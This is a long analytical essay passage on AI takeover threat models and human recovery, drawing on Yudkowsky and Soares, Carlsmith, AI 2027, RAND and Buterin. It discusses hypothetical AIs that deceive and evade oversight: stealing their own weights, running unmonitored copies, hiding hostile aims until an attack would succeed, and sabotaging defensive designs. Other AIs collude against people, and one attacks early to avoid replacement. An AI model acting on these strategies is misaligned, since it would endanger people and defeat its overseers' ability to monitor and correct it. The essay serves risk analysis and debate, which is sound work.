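Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, imagine such an attack in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) summarizes the story in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. An AI called Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs a copy of itself that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves,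 and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

The pandemic kills the people a defender would need to mobilize, and it lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. When intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. The surprise lasts because the victims never learn they have an opponent.

Kraus finds this hard to believe. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI regulations. People living with such capable AIs would probably at least consider that one of them was responsible. The story does show that an attacker can prevent recovery without killing everyone at once. If nothing physical slows it down, it only has to keep the survivors from organizing until it is too strong for them to stop.

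### Methods the defender cannot understand

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot think of all its possible strategies or predict precisely what it can do. A novice cannot foresee everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program is therefore uncontainable in chess and containable everywhere else.

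An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people don't, and can use them to make plans that people would not recognize as good. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would see the sense in running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not in a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the facts that explain why it works, such as that a gas gets colder as it expands.

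A defender facing a strongly uncontainable attacker would lack the rough understanding that helped the Americans counter the Zero and the Israelis counter the Sagger.

However, Yudkowsky's definition concerns plans that people see in advance. Someone from the eleventh century standing next to a working air conditioner would feel the cold air, and could stop it by smashing the machine. Defenders have sometimes found partial counters to weapons, as Israeli pilots did in 1973 by flying higher. Such trial and error requires time and survivors, so a method that humans do not understand would be most dangerous if it also worked fast or left few people able to respond.

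Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing how. Their example, in the online supplement to their book (*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*), is the chess program Stockfish. People can easily predict that Stockfish will beat them, even though they cannot predict its moves. This answers critics who ask for a detailed plan of attack and treat its absence as proof of safety. But people are confident about Stockfish because chess programs have beaten humans in many games with fixed rules. Superintelligence has no such record, and a war has no fixed rules or equal starting positions.

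### Failing at alignment and losing the fight

People often merge two claims about superintelligence. The first is that alignment must succeed on the first critical try. Alignment is the work of giving an AI goals that its makers can safely live with, and the first critical try is the first time an AI could disempower humanity if its makers had failed to align it. The second claim is that humanity would lose the fight if alignment failed.

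Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these claims in different chapters. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6* accompanies a chapter called "We'd Lose", about the fight, and its *Resources for Chapter 10* accompanies "A Cursed Problem", about alignment. Kraus also treats them as separate questions, and adds that intelligence is not the same as power. A simple formula shows how they fit together:

chance of permanent defeat = chance that alignment fails × chance that humanity loses if it does

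If, for illustration, alignment has a 40% chance of failing and humanity has a 50% chance of losing the fight that follows, the chance of permanent defeat is 20%. If humanity were certain to lose that fight, the chance of permanent defeat would be 40%. Evidence that alignment is difficult affects only the first figure. Even if humanity could not win a fight, it would be safe from this danger if every superintelligence were aligned.

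The claim that humanity has only one try at alignment also depends on the claim that it would lose a fight with a superintelligence. An attempt at alignment is critical only if people cannot recover from its failure. If humanity could survive an attack and regain control, the failure would be terrible, but the AI's makers could learn from it. So it would be circular to argue that humanity would lose because it has only one try.

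### Before and after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can properly test alignment in advance. "Before" is the period when AIs are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. "After" begins when one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Engineers have to develop their methods before this point, and those methods have to keep working after it.

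They compare the problem to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour doesn't show what he would do with an army. Similarly, a weak AI that reasons correctly would conclude that it has no realistic chance of killing everyone.

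Developers might try to test a weak AI by tricking it into thinking it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on AIs that are easy enough to fool. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from building one yourself and understanding it in detail. Developers might instead try to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would think if it had a real opportunity. That would require a theory of how its mind works, which nobody could fully test until the opportunity was real. The AI's mind might change as it became superintelligent, and any successors it built might think differently.

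A theory can have a great deal of evidence behind it and still fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions, but anyone who used it to send a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as the slight difference between Mercury's predicted and observed orbits.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand their subject well. They think the present understanding of AI is nowhere near good enough.

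### Irretrievability

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares building an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Nobody could travel there to repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery better, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive updates. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

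Yudkowsky concludes that being able to correct errors does not remove the underlying danger, because an error can destroy that ability. Egypt's army failed in a similar way in 1967, when Amer's order to retreat threw it into chaos. A superintelligence might cause this kind of failure by attacking the networks and institutions that people would use to organize a response.

He calls a project "oneshot" if a bad enough failure means nobody can try again, even though people can correct smaller mistakes along the way. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out.

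Yudkowsky also uses the example of France, which built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to prevent a sudden German victory. In 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes instead. He writes that in a war for a country's survival "you only get one try". The French had lost by the time they learned what was wrong with their defences.

The French case shows that an opening defeat can decide a war, but it often doesn't. The Soviet Union, the United States and Israel made mistakes almost as bad and recovered. Their recoveries are consistent with Yudkowsky's definition, which treats everything a country does in a war as a single try, so that the Soviet disasters of 1941 were mistakes within a try that eventually succeeded. A war can therefore be oneshot even if its first blow doesn't decide it. To show that humanity could not recover from a superintelligence's first blow, Yudkowsky needs the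 separate claim that humanity would lose the fight.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that having only one try is not frightening by itself. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned. You could not learn from that mistake, but you don't worry, because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith's central worry about AI is that the safer conditions might not be similar enough.

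He says the first critical try begins when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. From then on, human survival depends on what the AIs choose to do rather than on the limits of their abilities. People might not recognize that moment. If it passed safely, others could follow, since someone might build a more powerful AI that could also take over.

Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AIs could hold this advantage:

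| Type | What it means | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and has the means to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing communication between the AIs would not be enough |
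| Long-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power over a long period, even without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt |

A first critical try can be avoided if AIs never reach any of these positions. Carlsmith thinks it is possible that no single AI will ever be able to take over, and that this is worth working towards. It would require power to stay spread out as AI advances, and defensive technology to keep improving. This would be much harder if one AI could copy or improve itself very quickly, or started far ahead of the others.

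Preventing a coordination advantage is harder. Suppose AI A becomes so capable that people can restrain it only with the help of AIs B, C and D. If the four cooperated, they might be able to overpower everyone else, but they might have no private way to communicate. People might also restrain A with software that pursues no goals of its own, tools whose safety humans can check, or defences that are much easier to operate than to defeat. Carlsmith still thinks some group of AIs will probably gain such an advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

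Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a scheme for using AIs to police each other would itself get only one real try, because people could test it only in conditions where its failure would not be fatal. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky adds that superintelligences could negotiate a division of power that suited all of them and left humanity out. He argues that a balance between AIs would not protect people if none of the AIs cared about them. Carlsmith's point about communication is a partial answer, but he agrees that preventing coordination would be difficult once AIs were highly superintelligent.

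The distinction between short-term and long-term correlation matters for recovery because it affects how much time people have between attacks. Suppose one AI escapes from its developer and begins copying itself, and another AI later does the same in a different country. People may have contained the first AI by the time the second escapes if the gap is six months, but if it is only a few days, they have to fight both at once. Israel benefited from a similar delay in 1973, when Egyptian forces stayed near the Suez Canal while Israel dealt with Syria.

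AIs might act at about the same time without planning to. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once. One AI's attempt could also encourage others, either because it had weakened human defences or because they wanted a share of the gains. A defender could then face something like a coordinated attack with no messages to intercept.

### Would gradual progress give more chances?

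Many AI safety researchers think Yudkowsky underestimates how much people can learn before the first critical try. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that Yudkowsky moved too easily from saying that alignment must succeed on the first critical try to saying that people can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Carlsmith likewise notes that developers might catch weaker AIs trying to take over, and learn from that.

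Yudkowsky denies holding the stronger view. He argues that NASA learned a great deal from its earlier probes and would have failed much sooner without that experience, but that some of its later probes still failed. In his view, the outcome depends on whether people learn enough.

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier argues that people will have more than one chance if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thinks the claim of a single chance makes sense only if AIs suddenly become so different that studying earlier ones is no use. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares say too little about why they expect such a jump.

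The novelist and alignment researcher Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies with the example of an asteroid that astronomers discover shortly before it hits the Earth. Engineers' experience with spacecraft is useful, but they still get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because missing it would kill everyone. Harms agrees that slower progress would help by letting people practise on weaker AIs, but he does not count practice on an easier problem as another attempt at the final one.

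The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, objects to the idea of a threshold. In an online exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Bob, he replied that there will be many Bobs, as companies give successive AIs the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. Later AIs might in effect run a town, then a province, then a country. Barak expects any tendency to deceive people or pursue hidden aims to change gradually from one AI to the next, and to cause visible failures long before one of them could kill everyone.

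An attack could come without warning only if an early AI cared about little besides taking over, identified with later models, and left the attack to them. All the AIs in between would also have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at their other tasks. Barak considers this very unlikely. If disaster came, he would expect people to have had many chances and missed them all.

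Yudkowsky answers that even if change is continuous, lessons still have to carry over. The German army of 1940 crossed the border one battalion after another, but the French could not learn from the first battalions and rebuild their defences before the rest arrived. Other critics of Barak's view add that revealing hostile aims early would be foolish, so the AIs most able to take over would be the least likely to reveal theirs early.

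The two sides disagree about whether hostile behaviour would increase gradually as capability does, or stay hidden until an attack was likely to succeed. Suppose the first model has no chance of taking over, and each new model's chance is 10 percentage points higher than the last one's. If hostile models attack only when they have at least a 90% chance of winning, the first nine models behave well and the tenth attacks and probably wins. If some models attack at 30%, most of those attacks fail and people get a warning.

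Yudkowsky is therefore right that gradual progress does not guarantee a second chance. But the fact that lessons from weaker AIs must carry over to stronger ones does not show that they will fail to. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, has observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Kraus similarly asks why the authors expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could win. Without that break, he thinks, each generation of AIs could keep helping to align the next.

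Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, made a more precise objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but he thinks work with weaker AIs could substantially change the chance of disaster at each one, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about how much such work would help, and Marks does not think the essay settles the question.

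In another comment, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. The first launch into orbit is clearly a first try, but the eleventh launch of an identical space capsule hardly is, even with different astronauts. He thinks the first AI able to deceive and overpower its developers would be much closer to a first launch, partly because an AI, unlike a rocket, might be able to tell whether it is being tested. He also expects several critical tries as AIs build more capable successors. If each try independently has a two-thirds chance of success, humanity has a 44% chance of getting through two and a 30% chance of getting through three.

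Kokotajlo puts the overall chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies keep racing each other, though he calls this a loose judgement. Barak is far more optimistic, but he accepts that AIs could eventually become part of so much infrastructure that they could cause human extinction if they all turned on people at once.

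## What could stop a superintelligent attacker from finishing

A superintelligence might start an attack it could not finish. It would need electricity and working computers throughout, and people currently supply both. Some people would be hard to reach, and others might have AIs to help defend them. The attacker might also overestimate its strength and attack too early.

### Dependence on human industry

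In 2022 Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts points out that the AI would then be in serious trouble. Its computers run on electricity from grids that people operate. Power plants and grids have many parts that break, and people make and install the replacements.

The computers also wear out. AI Impacts gives a lifetime of about five to seven years for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Making new GPUs requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers at these companies learned much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience, and other organizations have struggled to reproduce that knowledge. A robot with hands as good as a person's would still have to learn these skills.

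An AI could learn to do all this before it attacked. AI Impacts thinks that it would have to practise to avoid staking its future on untested skills, and that people would notice it practising. It is much easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or running its own power grid than to check its aims. The AI could instead force or persuade skilled workers to keep working, but it would need all the essential ones to cooperate, and they are scattered across the world.

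The argument about chips is weaker than it looks, because an AI that needed only a tenth of the chips it had captured could use them in ten successive batches. If each batch lasted six years and the stored chips did not deteriorate, it would have 60 years to learn to make more. Power and repairs would be much more urgent. A reader commenting below the article similarly complains that it overlooks partial solutions a motivated AI would find. The reader thinks the interesting question is how long the AI would need people.

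People might also see the AI practising and welcome it. A company that asked an AI to automate a chip factory would be pleased if it succeeded. AI Impacts considers it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, but an AI could gain the same skills by automating one factory after another.

Dependence would restrain an AI only if it cared about the future. AI Impacts argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power, but accepts that it might still destroy humanity and itself, much as some murderers also kill themselves.

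An AI with long-term goals would have good reason to wait until robots could replace human workers, or to take control and keep people working. Humanity would survive under such control, but it would not have recovered, because people could no longer pursue their own aims. They would have some bargaining power, since they could stop work or sabotage the machinery. But most workers in German-occupied Europe kept the factories and railways running, even though Germany badly needed their labor.

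### The RAND study of extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organization, tried to work out how an AI could kill every human. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and did not count the collapse of civilization as success.

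Nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it could not target everyone directly or irradiate all the farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and some people would most likely survive the nuclear winter.

Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. The RAND team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them after society had collapsed. By then, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND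 wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The team could not establish whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

The climate findings came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons would be enough, less than the amount of plastic people produce each year. The team called this a true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. An AI would also have to hide chemical production on that scale from international monitoring.

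According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep working without people. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

Combining the routes would make extinction easier. According to the report, a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if the AI also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Any survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

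These findings are fairly good evidence that killing everyone is hard, but much weaker evidence that humanity could recover. About 800,000 survivors would average 4,000 per country. They might rebuild over many generations if nobody interfered, but they could hardly defeat an AI that still had working factories and drones.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, makes a stronger version of this objection. It argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The figure leaves out the soldiers who had died in the previous days of fighting, but the argument still holds. An AI that had taken control could also kill people later, by any method and at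 any speed.

The Observatory also objects that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligence would use one of these three routes. This is fair, but nobody can measure the difficulty of an undescribed method. The Observatory itself finds it frustrating that arguments about AI and extinction depend so much on which scenarios people find plausible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from the permanent collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over their future. It argues that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. RAND's study shows how hard that is. But someone who predicts disempowerment does not need to explain how an AI would reach every isolated village.

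### Buterin's case for defence

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and change the world. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

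Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than the scenario predicts, but he accepts its technology for the sake of argument and asks why only the attacker benefits from it. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet everyone else's defences barely improve.

Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of 4. Devices that immediately told people they were infected could cut it by another factor of 3, because people would isolate themselves, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). In an unprotected population, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer,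 so an outbreak would stop growing. Sensors that detected unknown viruses would also make it hard for a biological weapon to spread undetected.

The factors multiply like this only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, and the measures would not help people whom the AI infected directly. Buterin admits that his argument about disease does not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules). He doubts that either could give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

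Buterin also thinks that hacking will get harder. An attacker with the only superintelligent program for finding bugs could do a lot of damage, but if everyone had one, developers would find the bugs before releasing their software. Some bugs would remain in unimportant programs, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligence could not write secure code for those systems, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

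To defend against persuasion, he wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices, are loyal to them, and warn them when someone is manipulating them. These AIs could help even if they were slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Getting them to everyone would be slow, so the most important users would be politicians, officials and programmers.

Buterin says these defences work only if the attacker doesn't control all the authorities that provide physical security, can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and doesn't control public discussion so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

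He does not expect people to win cleanly either, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position. If the AI values its present position at 60, victory at 100 and defeat at 0, it should attack only when its chance of winning is above 60%. Defences that lower that chance from 90% to 50% would therefore deter it, unless it could raise its chance above 60% again by waiting.

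### Defences built by the attacker

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the discussion with other researchers, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people could think of. He also objected that in the AI 2027 scenario all the best AIs belong to one hostile alliance, so people would be asking those AIs to design the air filters, virus sensors and secure software. If any of these threatened the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

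In 1941 the Germans could bomb or capture a Soviet factory, but they could not make one in the Urals build defective tanks. The war would have resembled the AI 2027 scenario only if German engineers had designed the Soviet tanks, run the evacuated factories and written the reports on how the tanks performed. The Soviet Union would then have had plenty of industry and workers, but little it could safely use against Germany.

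Sabotage of this kind could be hard to recognize because equipment also fails for ordinary reasons. Nobody had sabotaged the US Navy's torpedoes, for example, but they were defective, and the Navy took years to accept it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks people would have a reasonable chance of catching the AIs if they held back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to.

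Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what such evidence means. He compared the AIs to OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would stop the company from gathering too much power, and he expects it would be carrying out none of them. Yet this would not convince most people that the company was acting in bad faith. An AI could likewise fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

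Lukas Finnveden, another participant, answered that pressure from a few charities might achieve little, but pressure from the government and most of society would have a substantial effect. An AI company whose whole staff demanded good defences would be closer to the second case. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried junior employees. Davidson also thought a company was unlikely to make the necessary effort. Their disagreement is therefore more about how hard an AI's makers would look for sabotage than about what sabotage it could hide.

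### Would a six-month lag matter?

If a rival company had AIs that really were on humanity's side, people would not have to rely on the attacker's designs. Kokotajlo doubts such a rival would exist. He expects the leading company to merge with its competitors or drive them out of business, and he thinks making an AI safe would probably put a company more than three months behind. If the friendly AIs were six months behind, he fears they would lose.

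Davidson thinks a six-month lag "seems fine", because building large-scale infrastructure and taking over would take years. Suppose the leading AI needs three years to build the robots and factories for an attack. A rival six months behind would have two and a half years to prepare after reaching the same level of research. If the leader needed only three months, the attack would be over before the rival caught up.

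The lag also matters because it gives the leader more robots. If both sides follow the same path six months apart, the leader's advantage depends on how quickly the number of robots doubles:

| Time for robot numbers to double | Leader's robots for each one the follower has |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 64 |

Davidson's other work gives a reason to worry about the bottom row. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. AIs would first direct human workers, then robots would replace the workers, and nanotechnology might follow. They think physical labour could eventually double in days. A six-month lag might therefore be tolerable early in this process and disastrous later.

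Defences that saved many lives might still not let people recover. Kokotajlo accepts that a real takeover might look more like a messy war than the quick massacre in AI 2027. But even if France's power grid and networks resisted hacking, France would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by American and Chinese factories, and it could lose even if much of its population and industry survived.

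A balance between rival AIs might fail too. Finnveden, like Yudkowsky, thinks several hostile superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity. Davidson asks why one of them would not side with people and expose the rest. People could offer it a share of future resources and use the courts to make the promise believable, while an AI planning a coup would already be breaking the law and lying. Thane Ruthenis replies that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden supports trying such deals but does not think they would reliably prevent a takeover.

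Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences in time even if they could. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally kept ahead, there was no AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. This is only one example, but it shows that a defence may be missing because nobody bothered to build it, so Davidson's extra years would help only if people used them to build defences.

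### An attack that comes too early

An AI might attack before it was strong enough. It would have to predict how governments, armies and billions of people would respond, and it could not rehearse the whole attack without risking discovery. German planners in 1941 had studied the Soviet army and still badly underestimated its size.

The AI might also be unable to wait. If its makers were about to replace it with a model that had different aims, it would soon have no chance of winning. An AI that cared only about winning might then attack even if its chance of success were only 10%.

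The more hostile AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one attacks too soon. If each has a 5% chance of doing so and they decide independently, the chance of no early attack falls from 95% with one AI to about 36% (0.95^20) with 20. Early attackers would tend to be the worst judges of their own strength, so they would probably be easier to defeat.

But AIs might not make independent mistakes. Demski notes that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Twenty copies of one model might all be equally cautious, which would keep the chance of an early attack close to 5%. A single AI that became superintelligent very quickly might never go through a stage where it was strong enough to attack but too weak to win.

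If an early attack failed, people would learn that AIs could be hostile and might discover how this one had hidden its plans. They would also still have the time and industry that a successful attack might have taken. However, other hostile AIs might attack before people could improve their security.

### Would people understand the warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from warning shots. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it at the last moment. They think a disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and that the survivors might draw the wrong lesson from it.

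Suppose a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people using AI, and that they needed to build a better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent AI would have seen through the trick.

People can also get used to smaller warnings. By August 2025, according to If Anyone Builds It, AIs had cheated on programming tasks, lied to their makers and tried to escape from their servers in laboratory tests. Around 2010, some people had said that the world would take notice if an AI did such things. But the tests seemed contrived, the AIs did these things only some of the time, and each attempt made the next less newsworthy.

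To learn from a failure, people also have to find its cause. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies can't learn from failures this way, because nobody understands in comparable detail what happens inside an AI. When an AI misbehaves, its makers retrain it until the behaviour is rare.

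Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that governments would respond well. The COVID pandemic drew the world's attention to dangerous viruses, and scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. Yet by August 2025 there was little international effort to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government were ready to propose one.

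Their examples support part of the case. Governments did little about virus research after COVID, but scientists developed COVID vaccines within a year, so people responded much better to the immediate threat than to the possible next one. That habit would be dangerous if the next AI to attack were much stronger. Americans knew within hours who had bombed Pearl Harbor, but after an AI attack, people might spend months arguing about whether to blame the AI, its makers or a criminal who had used it.

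A superintelligence could be better than people at nearly everything and still misjudge a war, which depends on many things nobody can know in advance. So Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident that a superintelligence would never give a warning.

### How evidence could settle the question

The growth of robot production would help to show how long an AI would depend on people. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. The table gives their figures for robots made per year:

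| | 2025 | Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | Possible if expansion goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

One limit is the time it takes to build new factories, which is at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Another is the supply of precision gears. A typical humanoid robot needs six gearboxes of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, because the gears are much easier to make than computer chips.

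They also looked at how wars affected production. American output of fighter aircraft grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. From this and similar cases, they estimate that a surge in demand could make the output of established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months. At that rate, a six-month lead would give one side only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many robots as the other, which supports Davidson.

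An AI's dependence on human workers offers less reassurance. If production of humanoid robots grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would make about 7.5 million over those three years. Running around the clock, these robots could work as many hours as about 30 million people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for charging and repairs. That is more than twice the number of people who work in American manufacturing. If the robots were skilled enough, an AI might be able to run the power plants and factories it needed within a few years of the surge in production, without having replaced most human workers.

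Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superintelligence might expand faster. A six-month lag will look much more dangerous if robots begin to build their own factories and their numbers double every month or two, but the AI Impacts argument will remain strong, however many robots there are, if skilled people still have to install and repair the machines.

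Everyone could see a large robot buildup, but they could not infer an AI's intentions from robot numbers alone, because the buildup would look like an economic boom. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, and tens of thousands of people to build them.

Researchers could test the argument about sabotage more directly by telling one AI to hide flaws in a design for a virus sensor or a piece of security software, then seeing whether people using other AIs found them. If the checkers often found the flaws, that would support Buterin and Davidson, especially if the checkers were less capable than the saboteur. If the checkers usually failed, or if AIs from different companies covered for each other, Demski's objection would be much harder to answer. Even if the checks worked against today's AIs, they might fail against a superintelligence.

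The response to the next serious incident would also be evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It would count against them if investigators traced an AI's behaviour to a specific cause and governments made every company fix it before continuing. If companies instead retrained the AI, announced that the problem was under control, and released a more capable one a few months later, that would count in their favour.

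## How a defender can prepare to survive a first blow

After Pearl Harbor, the United States had time to build a new fleet. By the late 1950s, American strategists doubted that any country would get as much time in a nuclear war, because an attacker with hydrogen bombs could destroy the defender's cities, factories and armed forces within hours. The defender could rely only on what it had built beforehand that survived the attack.

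*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), a RAND paper, made the best-known case for building forces that would survive a first blow. Wohlstetter thought that even a small nuclear war would favour surprise and ready forces over the ability to mobilize, where the West had the advantage. An attacker could destroy the defending army and reach its objective before anyone could raise another.

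### Surviving in order to strike back

Wohlstetter argued that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if they can survive it. A second-strike force consists of weapons built and placed so that enough survive a first strike to retaliate. He was responding to most experts at the time, who thought nuclear war was very unlikely because both sides had the bomb and neither would risk using it first.

The journalist Richard Rovere suggested that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles, since only a madman would risk ten such explosions. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything except a bomb crater opening beneath them. He put a bomber's chance of surviving an attack on that scale at about one in a million.

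In his analysis, a second-strike force has to do six things:

1. Operate safely and affordably for years of peace.
2. Survive the enemy's attack.
3. Receive the decision to retaliate.
4. Reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. Get past the enemy's fighters and missiles.
6. Destroy its targets, even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities.

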